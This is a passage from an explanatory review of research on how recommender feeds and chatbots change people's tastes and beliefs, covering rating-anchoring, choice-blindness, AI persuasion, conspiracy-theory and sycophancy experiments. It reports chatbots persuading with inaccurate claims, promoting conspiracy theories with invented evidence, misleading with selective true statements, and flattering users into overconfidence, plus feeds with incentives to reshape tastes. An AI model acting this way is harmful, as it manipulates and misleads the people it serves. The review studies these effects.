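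Kanwal and Tran have since proposed treating alignment as a problem in control engineering, which deals with steering systems as they change. As with the penalty in the 2022 simulation, someone would still have to decide which changes in preference are acceptable.

### From an incentive to a deployed system

Researchers can use a model to prove that an incentive follows from certain assumptions. The assumptions here are not far-fetched, since recommendations plausibly affect what people want and some tastes do produce more engagement than others. Working with these models has also corrected some natural guesses. For example, a system trained on people's original preferences can still have an incentive to change them, and a shorter horizon is not always safer.

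The simulations cannot show that any deployed system acts on the incentive. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive may be present in a real feed without being revealed, or revealed without the system pursuing it. The feed code that X has published scores each post mainly by the reactions it is likely to get, which is close to a myopic target. A long-horizon recommender might lack the data to discover that showing diet clips in March leads to more viewing in July. Real tastes may also be harder to change than simulated ones. Each simulation fixed in advance how easily users would change, which would have to be measured in real people.

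Even evidence that a feed changes its users' tastes would not show that the system had learned to change them. Mara's interest in dieting could grow as a side effect of clips that the system selected only because she was likely to finish them. To show that changing her tastes improved the system's results and that it had learned to do this, researchers would have to compare it with the system that the same training would have produced if her tastes could not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans could make that comparison because their users were simulated, but no platform can hold real users' tastes fixed.

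## Laboratory experiments on tastes and choices

Experimenters test how easily real people's preferences change by randomly altering a recommendation and then measuring what people like, choose or pay. Random assignment means the groups differ only in what they were shown, so one group can serve as the baseline for another.

### A displayed rating and the viewer's own

In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported three experiments on whether a system's predicted rating changes the rating a person gives. The first covered 206 people who all watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them read a message saying that a recommender system expected them to give the show either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. The researchers had made both numbers up. A control group saw no prediction and gave the episode 3.22 stars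 on average. The other groups gave these ratings:

| When the message appeared | Told 4.5 stars | Told 1.5 stars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before, from a system described as an early test version | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

The difference of 0.70 stars is about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect. The difference of 0.25 could easily be chance.

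The second experiment used a real recommender system, which predicted how 197 people would rate a show they hadn't seen from their ratings of shows they knew. Some people then saw the true prediction, some saw a number 1.5 stars too high or too low, and others saw no prediction. On average, those who saw the inflated number rated the show 0.40 stars above the true prediction, and those who saw the deflated number rated it 0.12 stars below. Showing the true prediction didn't change the average rating compared with showing nothing, though it may have moved individual ratings closer to the prediction by lowering some and raising others.

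In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, many of them with an altered prediction beside them. Each star added to or taken from the prediction moved the rating by about 0.35 stars. Some people's ratings followed the alterations closely, and a few people's moved slightly the other way.

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, a 2022 review by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports that ratings generally shift by 0.35 stars for each star of change in the predicted rating. The television experiments suggest a smaller effect. In each of them, the high and low predictions were three stars apart, and the ratings differed by 0.70 and 0.52 stars, or 0.23 and 0.17 stars for each star of difference in the prediction.

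### Changed taste or anchored answer

An anchor is a number that pulls a later estimate towards it. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was more or less than 10%, and others whether it was more or less than 65%. Those given the lower number went on to guess a lower share. A viewer who feels vaguely positive about a sitcom might likewise start from the displayed prediction of 4.5 and stop at the first rating that seems plausible. In that case the prediction has changed her answer but not how much she enjoyed the show.

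The prediction might instead have put viewers in a receptive mood, so that they laughed more. If that were the main cause, the prediction should have had a larger effect when shown before the episode than after it. The researchers found no significant effect of timing and concluded that the prediction influences people while they are working out their answer. But with about thirty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. A prediction shown after the episode could also change which scenes a viewer remembers.

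The effect shrank when people heard that the system was still in testing, so they seem to have treated the prediction partly as evidence about how good the show was, rather than reacting to any number on the screen. The effect also doesn't depend on copying the number. In later experiments that the 2022 review describes, people named a price between 0 and 99 cents for digital songs. An extra star in the displayed prediction raised the price they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. Participants could really buy the songs, so these prices are better evidence than star ratings, which cost nothing to give. The prices still don't separate taste from belief, since a person may pay more because she trusts the system's prediction over her own first impression of a song.

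The most important result for feeds is that Adomavicius and colleagues found no detectable bias when lists of recommended items carried no predicted ratings, even though people knew that the system had picked the items for them. The lists did shift people's ratings when each item carried a predicted rating. Mara's feed doesn't predict her rating of a diet clip, so the anchoring experiments are weak evidence about its effects. They apply more directly to shops and film sites, where average ratings from other customers bias people about as much as personal predictions do, and showing both has no larger effect than showing one. The researchers also tried seven ways of displaying a prediction. Graphical displays caused less bias than numbers, but none of the seven removed it.

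Even if only the stated rating changes, the platform's records become less accurate. Suppose Mara would give a film 3 stars if left alone, but the system predicts 4. If seeing the prediction raises her rating by 0.35 stars, to 3.35, the recorded error is 0.65 stars instead of 1. The system then looks more accurate than it is, and engineers train the next version on the 3.35. Adomavicius and colleagues call this "preference pollution".

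### Popularity in parallel worlds

Feeds often show how many people have liked or watched something. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how such counts affect people's choices. The researchers' website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and download it. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds", and these participants also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

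This design lets researchers observe several histories of the same market, which they can't do in the real music business. With counts on display, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so in every world. Which songs became hits also varied between worlds. The songs that did best without counts rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In a second experiment, the site also sorted the songs by popularity, and both the popularity gap between songs and the variation between worlds grew. Part of that increase may have come from people trying whatever was at the top of the list.

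The eight groups had indistinguishable tastes at the start, so their different hits can't all reflect what people already wanted. But social influence can change what people download without changing their tastes. With 48 unknown songs and limited patience, it is sensible to try the ones that others have downloaded. Two people with identical tastes could therefore download different songs because they had sampled different ones. Participants could take part only once, so the experiment couldn't show whether they came to prefer the kind of music their group had favoured.

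The experiment is also relevant to reality coherence, because people in each world appeared to agree about music more than they would have if they had chosen independently. Someone who looked at one world's chart would have overestimated how much its members' tastes had in common.

That experiment showed listeners true counts. For *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and 12,207 people used the site. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the inversion did not last across the market as a whole, which suggests that a false signal can change many choices without overriding listeners' own judgment of the songs.

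### Whether choosing something makes people like it

If people come to like what they have chosen, a system that influences choices could gradually change tastes. Psychologists thought they had shown long ago that people do come to like what they choose. In the "free-choice" experiment that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant sense of inconsistency. A person who has rejected something she likes feels better if she decides that it wasn't so good.

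In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives extra information about what the person already liked, so researchers who sort items into "chosen" and "rejected" are partly sorting them by true liking.

Suppose Mara's true liking for poster A is 6 out of 10 and for poster B is 8, and neither ever changes. Each time she rates a poster, her rating is one point too high or one point too low, at random. One time in four she will rate A too high and B too low, giving both a 7. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose. She takes B, because she likes it more. When she rates the posters again, her errors average out to zero:

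| | True liking | First rating | Second rating, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster B (chosen) | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Poster A (rejected) | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The chosen poster has gained a point and the rejected one has lost one, so an experimenter would report a "spread" of 2 points and conclude that choosing had changed her taste. If her choices were also imprecise, so that she took B only three times in four, the average spread would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1 point. The average would fall to zero only if a coin toss decided which poster counted as chosen.

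Adding a control group that never chooses doesn't always help. On average, about a quarter of participants choose the item they had ranked lower. Many studies left these people out but compared the rest with the entire control group, which still included people who would have chosen their lower-ranked item. To show that the problem was real, Chen and Risen had some participants give both sets of ratings before they chose anything. The spread still appeared, even though the later choice couldn't have affected the ratings.

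*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) simulated people with fixed tastes and reproduced the classic findings in more detail. The false spread was large for difficult choices between items with equal ratings and barely visible for easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same difference, because easy choices leave little to regret, so decades of results showing this difference may not confirm the theory.

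Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem is mathematically incorrect, though a narrower version can be recovered. A false spread is therefore possible, as the posters show, but not inevitable. Real changes can still occur even if the design can show a change where there is none. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined experiments that avoid this problem and concluded that choosing itself changes preferences.

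Research on feeds can make the same mistake. Suppose a platform finds that users who tapped on diet clips in March report more interest in dieting in June than they did in February. Some of them may already have been more interested in February than their answers suggested, and their taps revealed it.

### Choices people never made

One way to avoid the problem is to randomly vary what people believe they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, did this with a card trick. They showed 40 people, mostly students, fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had not chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 11% of these swaps at once and another 9% while rating the faces. For a further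 13%, they said at the end that something had seemed odd. In the remaining two-thirds, they explained a choice they had not made.

Participants later chose between the same pairs again, without any tricks, and rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. The table compares the swapped pairs with three similar pairs in which people received the face they had picked:

| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
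| Picked the original face again | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Original choice rated above the other face, just after choosing | 1.49 points | −0.35 points |
| Original choice rated above the other face, at the end | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

These figures include the swaps that people detected. When people hadn't noticed a swap, they picked their original face again only 43.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they had. Noticing may not fully explain this difference, because people with only a slight preference may be both less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because the swaps were random. But the statistical tests treated 240 trials from only 40 people as independent, so they overstate the precision of the results.

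Participants also looked at the swapped face for longer, and familiarity can make things more attractive. In a second experiment, 20 people held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 88% when they had held the face they preferred. In another group of 20, who went through the trick, consistency fell from 83% to 62%. Familiarity might explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

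Johansson and colleagues favour the explanation that people learn what they like partly by observing what they seem to have done. This fits the idea of constructed preferences and suggests a risk with recommender systems. An app that tells Mara "because you love diet videos" might make her like them more, even if its record of her behaviour is a poor guide to her tastes. However, nobody in the experiment received such messages, and holding a photograph while explaining one's choice is more vivid evidence than a label on a screen.

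The effect extends beyond photographs. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, asked supermarket shoppers which of two varieties of jam or tea they preferred. The experimenters then secretly switched the containers' contents before the shoppers tried their "choice" again and explained it. The shoppers often failed to notice the switch.

Participants in the experiment with faces learned of the trick only after the final ratings, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have kept the new preference once they knew how it arose, which is the test that Christman's account of autonomy requires.

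### How long the changes last

All the measurements in the experiment with faces took place in one session. Related experiments, in which people choose "blind", have followed participants for longer. In one that Johansson and colleagues describe, Tali Sharot and others asked people to choose between two holiday destinations that were supposedly flashing past too fast to see. The screen actually showed nonsense symbols, so the choices could not reflect people's tastes. People still raised their rating of the destination they believed they had chosen, and a follow-up found some of these changes up to three years later. In another experiment, people who had decided to pay before an unknown smell arrived rated it as more pleasant, both immediately and a week later.

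The effects in such studies tend to be small. Izuma and Murayama found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations across four studies that addressed Chen and Risen's criticism. The effect on the final ratings of faces was larger, at 0.73, but it was measured on the same day.

PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* also describes a three-year effect on ratings of holiday destinations, which appeared when people had chosen for themselves but not when a computer had told them what to choose. If this holds for feeds, a clip that Mara taps on may affect her tastes more than one that plays automatically. However, the contrast is weak evidence on its own. Free choices reveal existing tastes, unlike instructed ones, so Chen and Risen's artefact would produce the same pattern unless the researchers corrected for it.

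There is less evidence on how long the effects of recommendations last. Adomavicius and colleagues note that most experiments have measured only immediate effects, and they suggest testing people again after a day, a week or a month. They also leave open whether the bias builds up with each misleading prediction or whether people learn to ignore a system whose predictions keep disagreeing with their experience. The largest sum at stake in the song experiments was 99 cents, and people had little reason to resist a wrong prediction about a sitcom. People may defend a preference about their health or career more firmly, but they also have less practice at such choices and fewer chances to find out that they were wrong.

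The influences in these experiments were also simple: a number, a download count or a switched photograph. A chatbot can give Mara reasons for buying a meal plan, answer her objections and adapt to what she has told it about herself. That could make it more persuasive than a star rating, or it could make its sales pitch easier to spot. An experiment with displayed ratings can't show which, because a rating doesn't give reasons or respond to objections.

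## Experiments on opinions and factual beliefs

Chatbots do give reasons, and this makes their influence harder to judge. If Mara gives up her diet because a chatbot told her about a medical trial, she may simply have learned something. There are at least three ways to test whether the conversation distorted her belief:

1. Were the chatbot's claims accurate?
2. Is her new belief more accurate than her old one?
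3. Was she aware of the influence?

These tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a strict diet improved the health of only 20 of the 100 people in a trial. A chatbot that accurately describes those 20 and leaves out the other 80 makes no false claim, but Mara may end up believing that the diet usually works. Another chatbot might invent a study and convince her that the diet usually doesn't work, which is true. Either chatbot could tell her at the start which side it would argue for, making her fully aware of its aim.

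### How far a conversation moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In conversations averaging nine minutes, four commercial models moved people 8.6 to 11.8 points further than the control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

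The researchers then compared what made a chatbot more persuasive:

| Difference between chatbots | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
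| Tailoring the conversation to the individual | 0.43 |

Tailoring messages to each person made little difference, although much of the public worry about AI persuasion is about messages that target individual weak points. The most effective changes tended to make the chatbot state more checkable factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the chatbot to persuade.

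Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation by slowing the AI down. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a control group that chatted about a non-political topic, and AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. But the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI's advantage seems to have come more from the number of its arguments than from their quality.

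In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion during real election campaigns. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Another experiment concerned a ballot measure on psychedelics in Massachusetts. The conversations lasted three to five rounds but changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect persisted more than a month later. The figures for advertisements come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

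### Testing the claims

The most persuasive chatbots also made more mistakes. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining every persuasive feature would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

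The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. Telling one model to use fabricated information made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims were not detectably more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on voters, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones.

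Listeners can't be relied on to filter out inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Errors may also fall unevenly across the two sides of a debate. In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models were told to remain truthful, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025). Two voters who ask similar questions could therefore receive different amounts of false information, depending on which candidate their chatbot supports.

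### Testing the resulting belief

Conspiracy theories suit the second test because most of them are false. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to theories that are still developing. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a chatbot could increase belief just as well.

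Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories as false. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, and measured belief before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. These were the average changes:

| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
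|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

There was no control group that discussed another topic, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in such groups. Its absence matters little for comparing the two columns, since participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot.

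The Brier score, or squared error, measures the effect on accuracy. In the first experiment, people began with an average belief of 55. If the theory is false, a belief of 55 has an error of 0.30. Lowering that belief by 12.1 points cuts the error to 0.18, and raising it by 13.6 points increases the error to 0.47.

It would be odd to call the first of these changes a distortion. But GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a falsehood as away from it, so how far they moved depended little on which side had the better evidence. Being convinced was therefore almost no evidence that they had come closer to the truth. Being convinced by a good barrister is similarly weak evidence, which is why courts hear from both sides. Mara could get the same protection by asking a second chatbot to argue the opposite case, but she would have to think of it.

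The truth had some advantages. Among people who talked to the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Corrections also worked. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to about 6 points below its starting level. But this correction came immediately and addressed exactly the claims each person had heard, which rarely happens outside a laboratory.

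Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, partly because in 15% of these conversations it failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it. When it did follow its instructions, it kept 64% of the effect it had without the restriction. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, even the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call misleading people with true statements "paltering". The chatbot that describes only the twenty successful dieters does this too, since each of its claims is true.

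How developers train a model also makes a large difference. GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as the other recent models, but it promoted a theory as instructed in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to convince.

The second test is less useful for political opinions, since "taxes should rise" is neither true nor false. The British experiments measured agreement with policies, so a ten-point shift is not a gain or loss in accuracy. Researchers could instead measure the factual beliefs behind an opinion, such as how much money people think a tax would raise, and check whether those became more accurate.

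### Testing awareness

Persuasion is harder to notice when it comes from a writing assistant's suggestions than from an opponent in a debate. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' answers to a later survey. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice the bias. Those who spent several minutes on their paragraphs were also heavily influenced, so haste alone doesn't explain the result.

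*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in two newer experiments with 2,582 people. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while a control group did not. The assistant had more influence than similar suggestions shown as ordinary text, so seeing the biased ideas can't fully explain the effect. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that most users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

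*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such tools, suggests why users feel in control. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they could choose from. If Mara writes a post about dieting and the assistant offers three good points in favour, she might sincerely agree with all of them without ever getting to accept or reject the points against. The study can't show that this filtering changes opinions, but it fits the findings of the larger experiments.

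Warnings do reduce persuasion in some settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Over three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT tried to persuade each of them of the economists' view while staying truthful. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read a strongly worded message that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The people who read this warning also wrote more and argued back more.

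The two kinds of warning differed in several ways, and it is unclear which matters most. DiGiuseppe and Robison appealed to party loyalty, and their participants had an opponent to argue with, whereas someone accepting a suggested phrase has no obvious moment to object. The results also show that making people aware of AI influence can make their beliefs less accurate. The warned group was more suspicious of ChatGPT and ended up further from the economists' consensus, because in this case the chatbot was right.

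Knowing that someone wants to persuade you may also not be enough. The people in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their preferences. A listener has to know roughly what a one-sided case leaves out in order to correct for it. The third test is much harder to pass by that standard, and few participants in any of these experiments would have passed it.

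### Chatbots that agree with the user

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without promoting a position of its own. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to affirm either suggestion.

Agreement is evidence only if the chatbot is more likely to agree when the user is right. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

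odds after the reply = odds before × P(chatbot agrees | user is right) / P(chatbot agrees | user is wrong)

Suppose Mara thinks there is a 50% chance that her diet is healthy, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the chatbot agrees with 90% of users whether or not they are right, its agreement should not change her confidence. But if she assumes that it agrees with 80% of users who are right and only 20% of those who are wrong, its agreement raises her odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If she asks again tomorrow and treats the second reply as fresh evidence, her confidence rises to 94%. Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the chatbot is wrong. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a similar model, in which even a perfectly rational user grows more and more confident. The chatbot affirms an idea, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot affirms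 that too.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often AI endorses what users have done. Across eleven models, it did so 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

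The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table shows the ratings after approval minus the ratings after disapproval:

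| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smaller when people discussed their own lives, where they knew much more than the chatbot did. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined disputes, 75% of those who had met disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met approval.

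These figures overstate the effect of flattery alone, because there was no neutral chatbot for comparison. In the live chats, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the gap may therefore come from people who felt worse about themselves after a scolding. The researchers considered neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as approval.

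It is also unclear which group in the live chats ended up with the more accurate view. The imagined disputes could at least be compared with the Reddit community's verdict, but no outsider had judged the participants' own conflicts, and a chatbot that condemns every user is no more responsive to the facts than one that praises every user. Participants stated their intentions straight after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether those who planned to apologise did so.

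The results on trust don't depend on who was right. People rated the approving replies as better, trusted their source more and said they were more likely to come back. If developers train on such ratings, they will reward flattery. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply influenced them just as much.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues studied political views in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), with 3,285 participants, four topics and four language models. They recorded people's views and certainty before randomly assigning them to a chatbot. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, so someone relying on her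 own sense of bias would be on guard against the disagreeable chatbot rather than the one that made her views more extreme.

Their experiments also separated validation from the one-sided selection of facts that usually accompanies it in flattery. Validation made the conversations enjoyable, but the one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain. A developer who only made a chatbot less gushing might therefore leave most of its effect on beliefs in place. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a warm tone influenced people's judgements no more than a neutral one.

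### When people and AI learn from each other

So far the bias has come from an instruction or from training on approval, but it can also start with users. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed how an AI system can amplify a small human error and pass it back. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time.

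The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. This happened because a program can't predict each answer from the faces when people's answers are inconsistent, but it can improve its score by guessing the more common answer. In an extreme case, the researchers trained the program on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". It then answered "sad" every time, which is the best strategy when the faces carry no information about the labels.

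Another 50 people then did the task, giving their own answer on each trial before they saw the program's, so they couldn't just copy it. They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the program, 56.3% while working with it, and 61.4% by the last block of trials. The bias didn't grow when participants saw other people's answers instead of the program's. It grew less when they thought the program was a person, so part of the effect came from their trust in machines.

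This is a clear case of distortion by the second test, since the correct answer was always known. It also does poorly on the third test, because Glickman and Sharot report that their participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. Working with an accurate AI, however, improved people's judgements. The first experiment also ran the loop only once, since nobody used the last group's answers to train a new program. Whether the bias would keep growing over many rounds depends on how much other information people and programs have. Someone judging real faces usually has longer than half a second, and may find out later if she was wrong.

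### The case for doubting large effects

The first reason for scepticism is that the effects are small. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI-written arguments changed attitudes by only 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and that neither tailoring nor conversation was demonstrably better than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that tailoring adds little. But with far larger samples, they found a clear advantage for conversation, which weakens that part of the sceptical case.

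A better objection is that these researchers paid people to sit through a conversation with a persuader, often for ten minutes or more. Outside a survey, someone who disagrees with a chatbot can close the window, and people with little interest in politics may never start a conversation about it. Both teams led by Hackenburg name this as a major limit on what their results imply. Most participants also heard from only one side, whereas in a real campaign both candidates could use the same technology.

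The effects of persuasion can fade over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their experiments on opinions, and 2,782 responded, five to ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A separate experiment asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, about three times as much as talking to a professional fundraiser did. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

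The donations are evidence against the common suspicion that participants change their survey answers only to please the researchers. A shift that lasts for months is also hard to explain that way. Even a temporary change of mind can matter a great deal if it happens the day before an election or while someone is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine.

The newer experiments mostly support the older ones. Costello and colleagues again reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues again found that biased suggestions change writers' opinions. But many of these studies share researchers. Rand worked on the 2025 British study, the election study and all the work on conspiracy theories, and Mor Naaman worked on both sets of experiments with writing assistants. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that a short conversation changed people's views substantially, and their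 results are valuable partly because they come from a separate group.

Almost all of this evidence concerns the effects of a single conversation about one subject. Decay of the effect matters less for someone who talks to the same chatbot every day, because each conversation could renew it. But people might also become more careful with repeated use. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Nobody assigned people to use AI often, so frequent users may have been harder to persuade even before they started using it.

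## Field experiments on social media and video feeds

People open a feed many times a day, usually without a question in mind and without being paid to keep reading. In a field experiment, researchers change what some users see on their own accounts for days or months and leave other users' feeds alone. This is closer to Mara's situation than a single paid conversation with a chatbot. The results can be harder to interpret, though, because what people do on an app depends on both their tastes and their feed, and the feed keeps adjusting to their behavior during the experiment.

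### The 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to let seventeen outside academics run experiments on users who consented. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), Meta could not censor the findings. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes an outside evaluator who called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

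Three of the experiments each changed one feature of the feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Another experiment removed reshared posts from users' Facebook feeds. The last showed users about a third fewer posts from friends, groups and pages that shared their political leaning.

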